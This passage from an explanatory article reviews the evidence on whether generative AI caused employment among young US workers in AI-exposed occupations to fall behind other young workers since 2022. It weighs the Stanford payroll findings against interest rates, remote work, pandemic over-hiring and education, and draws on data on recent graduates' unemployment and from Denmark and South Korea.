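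The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard also shows that since November 2022, employment in the most exposed group has fallen by 4.5% a year among women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% a year among men of the same age. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed group, at 1.3% a year against 2.7%. The lab attributes most of the AI-related difference between the sexes to the jobs they do. About 65% of women in the sample work in the two most exposed groups, compared with about 51% of men.

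Richardson reports that in July, employment among workers aged 26 to 30 was down 2.1% over the year in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed ones. This gap of 3.9 percentage points is larger than the 3-point gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Employers may have begun to hire fewer people in their late twenties, but the gap would also appear if they had cut only their hiring of beginners. Someone who missed out on a first job as a junior programmer at 23 in 2023 would be 26 in 2026, so their absence from the job would now reduce employment in the older group.

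## Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap among young workers and leave its cause open. Anyone who treats it as proof that AI displaces young people is relying on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of other young workers.
2. It fell behind when generative AI came into use.
3. The losses appear where one would expect them if AI were doing beginners' work.
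4. Nothing else explains the losses.
5. Therefore, AI caused the gap.

The claim that AI alone explains the losses is the hardest to defend. In 2022 interest rates rose sharply, the pandemic hiring boom ended, and remote work was becoming permanent. Each of these could have slowed hiring for office jobs, either separately or together with AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, suggests that AI, remote work, interest rates and corrections after the hiring boom may all contribute to weak demand for beginners. So AI could have caused only part of the 19% gap.

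### Whether a general hiring slowdown would look the same

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet accept that young workers are struggling but argue that the choice of age group exaggerates how specific the problem is to them. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in AI not being blamed for job losses, but their argument is easy to check.

Suppose a profession employs the same number of people at every age from 22 to 65, and stops hiring at all ages for a year without dismissing anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

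A general hiring slowdown could explain why the losses appear among the young. It could explain why they appear in exposed occupations only if hiring also slowed more there, or if employment there depends more on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that employment in exposed occupations may depend more on hiring. These jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and a general slowdown would affect them more. But the researchers find a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in when people start work. They conclude that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the structure of the age groups can explain.

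That reply is convincing, but it shows only that hiring slowed more in exposed jobs, not why. The age pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the gap, because anything that slowed hiring in those jobs would have produced a similar pattern.

Job ads offer a more direct test. If AI replaces beginners, ads for junior positions should fall more than ads for senior ones in the same occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior ads leveled off sooner. A similar test by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), also found comparable declines for junior and senior roles, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes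 another study in which ads for occupations exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors.

These results count against the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners. However, a job ad does not always lead to a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can itself lead employers to post more ads that they have less intention of filling. The results also depend on how "junior" is defined. Iscenko and Curto Millet used a classification based on job titles and descriptions. Studies that use the years of experience an ad asks for have found that the junior share fell in exposed occupations, even with ads from the same data company.

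### Whether the decline began too early

Iscenko and Curto Millet object mainly to the timing. They used more than 238 million US job ads that the data company Lightcast gathered between September 2019 and August 2025. Ads for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November, whereas the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest rate increases in four decades that March.

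They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT quickly enough to explain the payroll data. Almost half of the decline in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT with privacy and security guarantees for companies until late August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services. In the third quarter of 2025, 12% were using it.

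Frank and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance records for January 2015 to October 2025. They estimate unemployment risk, the share of each occupational group's workers claiming benefits in each state and month. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The difference widened in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home, and narrowed sharply from early 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

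Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards. If AI had caused the increase, the rise would probably have continued as more firms adopted the technology. GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, but it is a tool for programmers and can't explain an earlier increase among office clerks, architects and engineers.

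The researchers then tested whether interest rates could explain the change. When they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, a rate of 5% accounted for most of the narrowing, and exposure had no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's release. The additional effect was large and highly significant when they left the interest rate out. Omitting interest rates could therefore lead researchers to attribute to AI an effect that it did not have. But this test relies on a single cycle of rate increases, so it is hard to separate the effect of interest rates from the effects of anything else that changed over the same months.

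The insurance records are also of little use for studying the people in the 19% gap. They cover all ages, group occupations into only 22 categories, and leave out most graduates looking for a first job, who usually can't claim benefits. To study graduates, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same point after graduation, the classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs. The shortfalls for both classes appeared before ChatGPT's release and changed little after it.

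Graduates who entered exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024 also seemed at first to have searched longer than their classmates. That difference disappeared for the class of 2023 when the researchers followed every class for the same 12 months. The profiles include no jobs that started after December 2024, so they can't show whether AI began to have an effect later.

### The Stanford reply on timing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and unexposed occupations diverged before ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points, well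 below that level.

The fall continued for more than three years instead of stopping once the earlier gain was gone. This is good evidence against the claim that the gap is only a correction after a temporary pandemic boom.

It is a weaker answer to the claim that the decline began without AI. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 0.4 points a month, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 0.4 points a month. The average pace was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. The two periods could still have different causes, with AI becoming the cause as the pandemic correction ended, but the average pace can be explained without such a change.

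Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now think the earliest losses, in late 2022 and 2023, were probably due at least partly to factors other than AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), they returned to the estimates that compare exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm, in which the relative decline becomes notable only in 2024.

This concession narrows the case for AI but makes it more plausible. By 2024, companies had been able to buy secure AI products for months, so the objection that firms had no time to react is much weaker. But the 2024 starting date comes from older within-firm estimates, which have since become less reliable. When the researchers applied their strict August 2025 rules for selecting firms to the revised data, the estimated decline in the most exposed group shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, while the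 decline in the next group was about as large as before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall. This would be strong evidence that interest rates weren't the cause if the gap measured current hiring rather than the number of people employed, which reflects several years of hiring.

Suppose firms hire everyone at 22, and in 2022 they permanently cut that hiring by a fifth. After one year, one of the four age cohorts in the 22–25 group is a fifth smaller, so the group is down 5%. It is down 10% after two years, 15% after three and 20% after four, even though hiring hasn't fallen further. In practice firms also hire people aged 23 to 25, so the group would adjust faster, and a single cut would have a harder time explaining a gap that still widens in the fourth year. Still, the gap could have grown until 2026 even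 if its cause had stopped growing. Supporters of the interest-rate explanation need to explain only why hiring in exposed jobs didn't recover when rates fell.

Another reply is that employers may have cut hiring before AI was good enough to do the work, because they expected it to improve and hiring fewer people is cheaper than dismissing them later. Such anticipation could explain a quick response to ChatGPT's release, but not a fall in job ads that began eight months earlier. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

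### Whether the losses match what AI can do

The best evidence in the payroll data that AI caused the gap is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Two other results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI played a role. When they replaced the Eloundou exposure scores with five other measures, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%. The decline for exposed young workers was also sharpest, at about 19%, in the states whose residents use Claude most, and smallest in the states whose residents use it least.

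The comparison of states is suggestive, but people in states with many technology and finance jobs would use Claude more regardless of hiring trends, and a downturn in those industries would also hurt those states more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education and remote work would not naturally produce a decline that is steepest in automated occupations and limited mostly to the young. Their point about automation is persuasive, but their point about age is less so, because a hiring slowdown affects the young first and remote work may make beginners in particular less attractive to employers.

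Frank and colleagues have evidence that the problem extends beyond jobs exposed to AI. Recent graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, and this pattern was, if anything, clearer than the pattern by exposure. After ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 took significantly fewer jobs than expected in each of the top seven pay deciles. This looks more like a general shortage of good graduate jobs than AI taking over particular tasks.

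They also used 3 million course syllabi to test whether AI had reduced the value of what students learn. Graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT, and slightly higher pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. But the extra pay associated with exposed first jobs fell by roughly 70%, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for beginners in those jobs. The coursework effects are modest and provide little evidence about displacement, because a firm that uses AI to write code may need fewer junior programmers and still prefer those who can check the code.

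### Interest rates as a rival explanation

Interest rates could explain the gap only if exposed jobs were more sensitive to them than other jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that they are. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Job ads for exposed occupations also fell more than other job ads in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

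Brynjolfsson and colleagues found instead that occupations exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is highly sensitive and barely exposed. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors of how employment in different occupations had responded to earlier rate changes. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the Zens study in support of their own view, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard.

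The Stanford team then adjusted the gap for interest rates and several other characteristics of occupations. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
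| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and college graduates together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates leaves the results almost unchanged in the sample of firms present since 2018. This is good evidence against a simple version of the interest-rate explanation, in which AI-exposed jobs suffered because they had always been more sensitive to borrowing costs.

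However, the researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the measure of sensitivity. It comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 interest rate increases affected software companies and consultancies. It also covers workers of all ages. If young accountants are more sensitive to interest rates than accountants in general, the adjustment would be too small.

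### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home has made beginners less attractive to hire. Supervising beginners is harder remotely, and so is learning by watching colleagues and asking them questions. Lambert and Schindler cite research finding that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their work, with the largest benefits for younger and newer staff. If beginners take longer to become useful, firms have more reason to hire experienced workers.

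The effects of remote work are easy to confuse with those of AI because both affect mostly the same occupations. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job ads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Their main outcome was the junior share of new hires. They first estimated the effect of each kind of exposure separately, then included both in the same regression to test whether AI exposure still mattered among jobs with the same exposure to remote work.

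Remote work and AI appear to reduce the junior share of new hires by similar amounts when each is analyzed separately. In the analysis by state and occupation, a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) lowers that share by 1.69 percentage points for remote work and 1.34 points for AI. When both are included in the same analysis, the remote work effect falls only slightly, to 1.42 points, while the AI effect falls to 0.41 points. Comparisons within firms give a similar result. By 2025, the junior share of new hires among financial analysts had fallen by about 5 percentage points relative to construction carpenters, who rarely work from home.

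The researchers also looked at actual remote work instead of exposure. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires and job ads by roughly 1 to 1.3 percentage points compared with similar firms that did not. The researchers had no equivalent measure of which firms adopted AI, so the comparison between the two causes still depends on exposure scores.

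Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's main analysis with ADP payroll data and found the reverse. When they included exposure to both AI and remote work, a typical difference in AI exposure lowered the junior share of new hires by 1.52 points in 2025, compared with 1.06 points when they included only AI exposure. Remote work no longer had a negative effect. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles instead of payroll records. Lambert and Schindler also defined "junior" by job titles and work histories, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

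Neither version settles whether AI caused the gap. The Stanford regression also gives a difference of 0.59 points for 2018, before the pandemic and ChatGPT, which is nearly as large as the 0.64 points for 2022. Something other than AI was therefore changing the junior share in 2018. But in Lambert and Schindler's analysis, AI exposure still had a significant effect on new hires in the United Kingdom after they accounted for remote work.

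Jobs that people can't easily do from home provide a better argument against remote work as the full explanation. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but usually work on site, and the Stanford team found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs of this kind too. Difficulty supervising people at home can't explain that slower growth. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market, and their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

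Remote work and AI may also be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work made it easier to replace beginners with AI, adjusting for remote work would also remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

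### Pandemic over-hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic hiring boom explain the gap. When they removed all computer occupations from the data, the estimate for young workers hardly changed. When they instead removed all firms in information technology and computer systems design, it was only slightly smaller.

This largely rules out an explanation confined to the technology industry. It also counts against the 2022 tax change, which Frank and colleagues mention as a hypothesis that no peer-reviewed study has tested. It doesn't rule out over-hiring elsewhere, because banks, consultancies and insurers, which remain in the data, could also have hired too many young people during the boom. The main evidence against this broader explanation is that the number of young staff fell far below its pre-pandemic level. Firms that had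 over-hired would need to hire less for a while, but they would have little reason to keep the number that far below it.

### Education

Controlling for the share of college graduates in an occupation is the only adjustment that greatly reduces the gap. Among firms present since 2018, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the other sample, it falls by more than two-thirds, to 5.9 points, and is no longer statistically significant.

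Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. For example, students who were in school or college during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have noticed. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so the effect would be larger there. Frank and colleagues favor this kind of explanation because a generally weak market for graduates would also fit their finding that recent graduating classes are missing from well-paid jobs.

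Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another interpretation, that education is part of how AI affects employment. If AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, jobs that require degrees should be the most affected. Comparing accountants only with other occupations that employ many graduates would then hide much of AI's effect, since it may be affecting those occupations in the same way.

They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. The true figure is closer to 18 points if education mostly reflects AI's ability to do graduates' work, and closer to 9 if education mostly reflects unrelated problems in the graduate job market.

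The data can't narrow that range much, because almost no occupations allow a fair comparison. College graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. This also makes the adjusted estimates imprecise. With all three adjustments, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the original one.

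Problems among graduates can't fully explain the gap, because young workers also lost ground in occupations that are exposed to AI but employ few graduates. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall and differed little by exposure. In these occupations, the decline seems to have more to do with the jobs being graduate jobs than with their exposure to AI.

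### Firms that adopt AI

All of these comparisons are based on occupations, and none shows whether the employers who stopped hiring young people were using AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a more direct test of whether AI caused the gap. The Stanford team can't do this with ADP's records because the firms are anonymized, but two other teams have done it with different data and reached different answers.

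*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job ads from 2015 to 2025 to study more than 280,000 US firms and about 65 million workers. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

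Junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. At the start of 2023 it began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and after six quarters the relative decline was about 9%. Senior employment showed no such change. As in the payroll data, the decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring.

They then compared junior and senior workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything common to the whole company, and the result was again about 9%. At adopting firms, junior employment also fell by roughly 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do became less common in the adopters' ads for junior jobs but not in those for senior jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is taking over beginners' work, because it concerns the tasks themselves.

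But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may differ in other ways that affect junior hiring. A firm that advertises for an AI specialist may also be reorganizing in other ways, such as replacing teams of beginners with fewer, more experienced staff. The comparison within firms would not remove the effect of that reorganization, because it affects juniors in particular. Remote work could cause the same problem, since firms that use it are more likely to adopt AI and may also hire fewer beginners.

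Hosseini and Lichtinger address some of these concerns. Junior employment did not differ significantly between adopters and other firms in the two years before a firm's first ad for an AI specialist, and it began to fall about two quarters after that ad. They also found no sign that unexpected interest rate changes affect junior workers more at adopting firms. Interest rates are therefore an unlikely explanation for their result, but adopters may still have changed strategy in a way that included both AI and fewer juniors. Frank and colleagues note that in Hosseini and Lichtinger's overall figures, junior employment had already flattened relative to senior employment by mid-2022.

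Even if AI caused the whole decline at these firms, it would explain only a small part of the national gap. If adopters employ about 16% of junior workers and cut their number by 9%, total junior employment falls by about 1.4%. To explain the rest, AI would need to have reduced hiring at many other firms too. That is possible, because staff can use AI without their employer advertising for a specialist. Such firms are classed as non-adopters in the study, so if AI reduced their junior hiring, the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters would be too small.

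Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no comparable effect in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official employment records. Some employers encouraged the use of chatbots and others did not, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of chatbots.

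*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. A version with two years of data after ChatGPT's release rules out effects larger than 2% and reports the same result for early-career jobs and for workplaces that invested heavily in AI. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, employment of early-career workers declined in Denmark, but not because of AI, since workplaces that adopted it created and eliminated jobs at the same rate as others.

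The Danish result is a serious problem for the view that AI use in general reduces hiring of young people. If it did, beginners should have done worse where employers encouraged AI use. However, the two studies define adoption very differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot mostly helps them do their existing work, whereas a firm that recruits an AI specialist may be planning to automate part of that work. The US losses are largest where people use AI for automation, so more of them should appear among the firms with specialists.

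The Danish comparison may also separate AI users from non-users less clearly, because employees can use chatbots at workplaces that don't encourage them. And if all employers hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, comparing employers won't reveal AI's effect in either country.

The studies also measure different outcomes. The Danish study uses earnings and hours, which mainly describe people who have jobs, whereas the US study counts junior positions. If beginners make up 7% of a workplace's staff and their number falls by 9%, total hours fall by only about 0.6%, too little for the Danish study to detect in a workplace's totals. But this can't explain why it found no effect in early-career jobs specifically.

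Finally, Danish firms may have used AI differently. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. It reports that these employers changed their staff's work, adding tasks such as checking AI's output, and that some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations. Both studies cover little beyond the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots answered questions and drafted text but rarely completed long tasks on their own. If AI's effect on hiring depends on firms handing whole tasks to it, the Danish results for 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to the wider gap of 2026.

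## What other data show about young workers

The 19% gap comes from the records of one payroll provider, ADP, so it may partly reflect who ADP's customers are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The difference is mostly in education, health care and public administration jobs, and they attribute part of it to revised survey weights.

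### ADP's customers and the country

The researchers tried to reproduce their result with the CPS, but it has too few young people in each occupation to give a clear answer. They then used the American Community Survey (ACS), which is much larger but ran only to 2024. In both the ACS and the ADP data, they compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows the difference for the youngest workers, in percentage points. A negative number means employment grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations.

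| Sector | ADP | ACS | Confidence interval for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

Across all sectors, the ACS gap is about a sixth of the ADP gap and is consistent with no gap. The ACS also counts part-time and self-employed people, but that doesn't explain why its gap is smaller. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the ACS data to full-time civilian employees, the gap was 1.9 points.

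The ACS and ADP data agree in white-collar industries, which is good evidence that the ADP pattern there is real. However, the ACS estimate is imprecise and is also consistent with a gap a third as large. In education, health and public administration, the relative employment of young people in exposed jobs rose a lot in the ACS data but fell slightly in the ADP data.

ACS employment totals for 2024 are also hard to compare with those for earlier years. The Census Bureau weights each respondent by the number of people that respondent represents, so that the survey adds up to the Bureau's population estimates. It revised those estimates substantially for 2024, mainly because it had a better method for measuring immigration. When a group's weights rise from one year to the next, its employment appears to grow even if nobody has found a job. The Bureau therefore advised users to compare percentages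 instead of totals where possible, but the Stanford comparison needs totals.

Counting respondents without weights increases the ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points and roughly halves the advantage of exposed jobs in education, health and public administration. This suggests that the revised weights explain some of the disagreement, but unweighted counts are flawed too, because they change when some groups become less willing to answer surveys. With or without weights, the national gap was at most about a third of ADP's. By mid-2026 the ADP gap on this measure had reached about 20 points. If the proportions stayed the same, the national gap would be between 3 and 7 points, but this is a rough extrapolation from data that end in 2024.

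Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned that young people missing from their sample may be working at firms outside it. The sample includes few firms with fewer than 10 employees and underrepresents retail and hospitality. If a bank in the sample hires fewer junior clerks and a hospital outside it hires them instead, ADP's records show a loss that the ACS doesn't. The gains for exposed workers in health, education and government are consistent with this happening often. New businesses may also have hired some of the missing workers, because Americans have been founding companies at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. But the researchers cite evidence that startups built around AI tend to be small and employ more senior people.

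*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) uses a wider age group, which avoids some of the noise. It estimates that employment of workers under 30 fell by about 5% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The decline is largest in the periods ending in 2026. Unlike the Stanford study, it finds no sign that exposed occupations were losing young workers before generative AI. Full-time and part-time employment of young people fell together, so the Stanford gap probably didn't result from counting only full-time workers.

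### Hiring in government records

The best support for the Stanford pattern outside ADP comes from the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Tucker (2026) used in *You're (not) Hired*. The indicators come from administrative records that link workers to their employers. They aren't limited to one payroll company's customers, and they count hires directly. Because they don't include occupations, Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York or construction in Ohio, by AI exposure.

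Hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed fifth of these combinations. Over the next 10 quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12% there after statistical adjustment, but was stable in less exposed industries. As in the ADP data, the main cause of the drop in employment was reduced hiring. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker found the same association between exposure and weaker hiring across most of the economy.

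By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, and employment had shrunk, so the same rate meant fewer young workers hired. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 400 a year, a rate of 40%. If employment falls to 880 and the rate is still 40%, the industry hires 352 a year, 48 fewer than before.

Tucker's 12% describes young people at employers with many exposed jobs. It includes workers in exposed industries whose own jobs AI can barely do, such as cleaners and security guards. The Stanford figure of 19% covers only young people in exposed jobs, so the two figures measure different things. Tucker's result still fits the lower Stanford estimates from within firms, which suggest that much of the 19% gap reflects slow growth at employers with many exposed young workers.

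The result is less clear after adjusting for what happened to older workers. Tucker used a triple difference, which adds a third comparison to a difference-in-differences. Suppose employment in exposed industries falls by 10% among young workers and 4% among older workers, while in other industries it falls by 2% and 1%. Young workers did 6 percentage points worse than older workers in exposed industries and 1 point worse elsewhere, so the triple difference is −5 points. This removes the effect of anything that hurts a whole industry.

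On this stricter measure, some evidence suggests that employment, hiring and separations had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. Tucker suggests remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Some of the 12% decline may therefore continue an older trend. But a slow trend from 2020 wouldn't explain why job gains and backfill hires (which replace people who have left) fell abruptly among young workers at ChatGPT's release in late 2022, compared with older workers in the same industries.

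AI may not explain such an early break either, since firms had barely had time to react. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. But rates don't appear to explain the rapid drop in hiring, because highly exposed industries weren't unusually sensitive to unexpected rate changes.

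### Unemployment among recent graduates

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu tested this with CPS data up to August 2026, which are more recent than any of the national data on employment by occupation. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in school.

They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so comparing a summer with the preceding winter would mislead. They also thought 2026 might be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to be detectable.

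The unemployment rate for these graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, down from 7.8% in summer 2024 but up from 6.3% in summer 2022, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The rate followed its usual seasonal pattern in 2026, rising in June and then starting to fall.

Fairlie and Wu then compared recent graduates with two other groups and found that their unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either. The first group, graduates aged 30 to 49, have similar qualifications but mostly have established careers, so a problem specific to beginners should raise recent graduates' unemployment relative to theirs. The second group, young workers without a degree, are also near the start of their careers but less often do office work, so a problem specific to graduate jobs should show up in that comparison.

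Fairlie and Wu also counted what they call the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but aren't officially unemployed because they haven't looked for one recently. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still showed no statistically significant increase in summer 2026. Discouragement among graduates who still want to work is therefore unlikely to be hiding a large rise in unemployment.

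The change in unemployment among recent graduates depends heavily on the base year. Their unemployment rate in 2026 was a percentage point higher than in 2022 but half a point lower than in 2024. If AI had already reduced hiring by 2024, as the payroll data suggest it might have, comparing 2026 with 2024 would leave out that part of the effect. Comparing 2026 with 2022 would cover the whole period, but 2022 was an unusually good year for job-seekers. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with all four preceding summers because they saw no obviously correct starting point.

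The group is also small. If the CPS reached 1,000 such graduates a month, or 3,000 over a summer, the margin of error on the change between two summers would be at least 1.3 percentage points. A real increase of one point could therefore fail the significance test. The study is good evidence against the spike in graduate unemployment that Fink feared, but not against a modest rise.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figures look worse. Its unemployment rate for recent graduates, cited by SIEPR, was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That rate is lower than Fairlie and Wu's 7.3% partly because it includes people up to age 27, who have had longer to find work, and was measured outside the summer, when unemployment is highest.

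Both sources show that graduates are having a harder time than in 2022 or early 2023. They differ less than the headlines suggest, because one reports a rise in unemployment among recent graduates and the other tests whether the latest summer was unusual. Part of that rise reflects a weaker job market for everyone. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by about 0.8 points in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed, which is half the increase among recent graduates.

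*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so EPI concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market for young workers. EPI also notes that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years.

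Young people without degrees may be doing even worse than their unemployment rate suggests. *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* reports that Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found many of them had given up looking for work. The two economists also found that, among everyone aged 25 and under except full-time students, employment had fallen more for those without degrees than for graduates. This makes Fairlie and Wu's result more convincing. When people without degrees stop looking for work, the comparison group's unemployment rate falls, which should make graduates look worse by contrast, but graduates' unemployment still showed no significant rise relative to that group's.

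In the ADP data, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%. That is hard to reconcile with a falling employment rate among young people without degrees, unless the young population grew quickly or ADP's long-established clients did better than other employers.

An average over all graduates can also hide losses among those who trained for jobs exposed to AI. The Economist analyzed ten years of surveys in which universities ask new graduates whether they are working, unemployed or studying. Between 2022 and 2024, the share in full-time work fell by only 1.5 percentage points among graduates of the least exposed fields, such as education, philosophy and civil engineering. Graduates of the most exposed fields, which include computer science, did much worse. The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* found a similar pattern by college major.

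Fairlie and Wu tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how much remote work it offered. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis with a similar result. The analysis found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

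### South Korea, France and the United Kingdom

Employment has also shifted from younger to older workers in South Korea. Employment among 15-to-29-year-olds dropped by 285,000 jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, according to a Bank of Korea report covered in The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). Sectors highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 jobs, or 94%, of the drop. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in information technology services and by 16.6% in computer programming. Over the same four years, people in their 50s gained 230,000 jobs, including 173,000 in exposed sectors.

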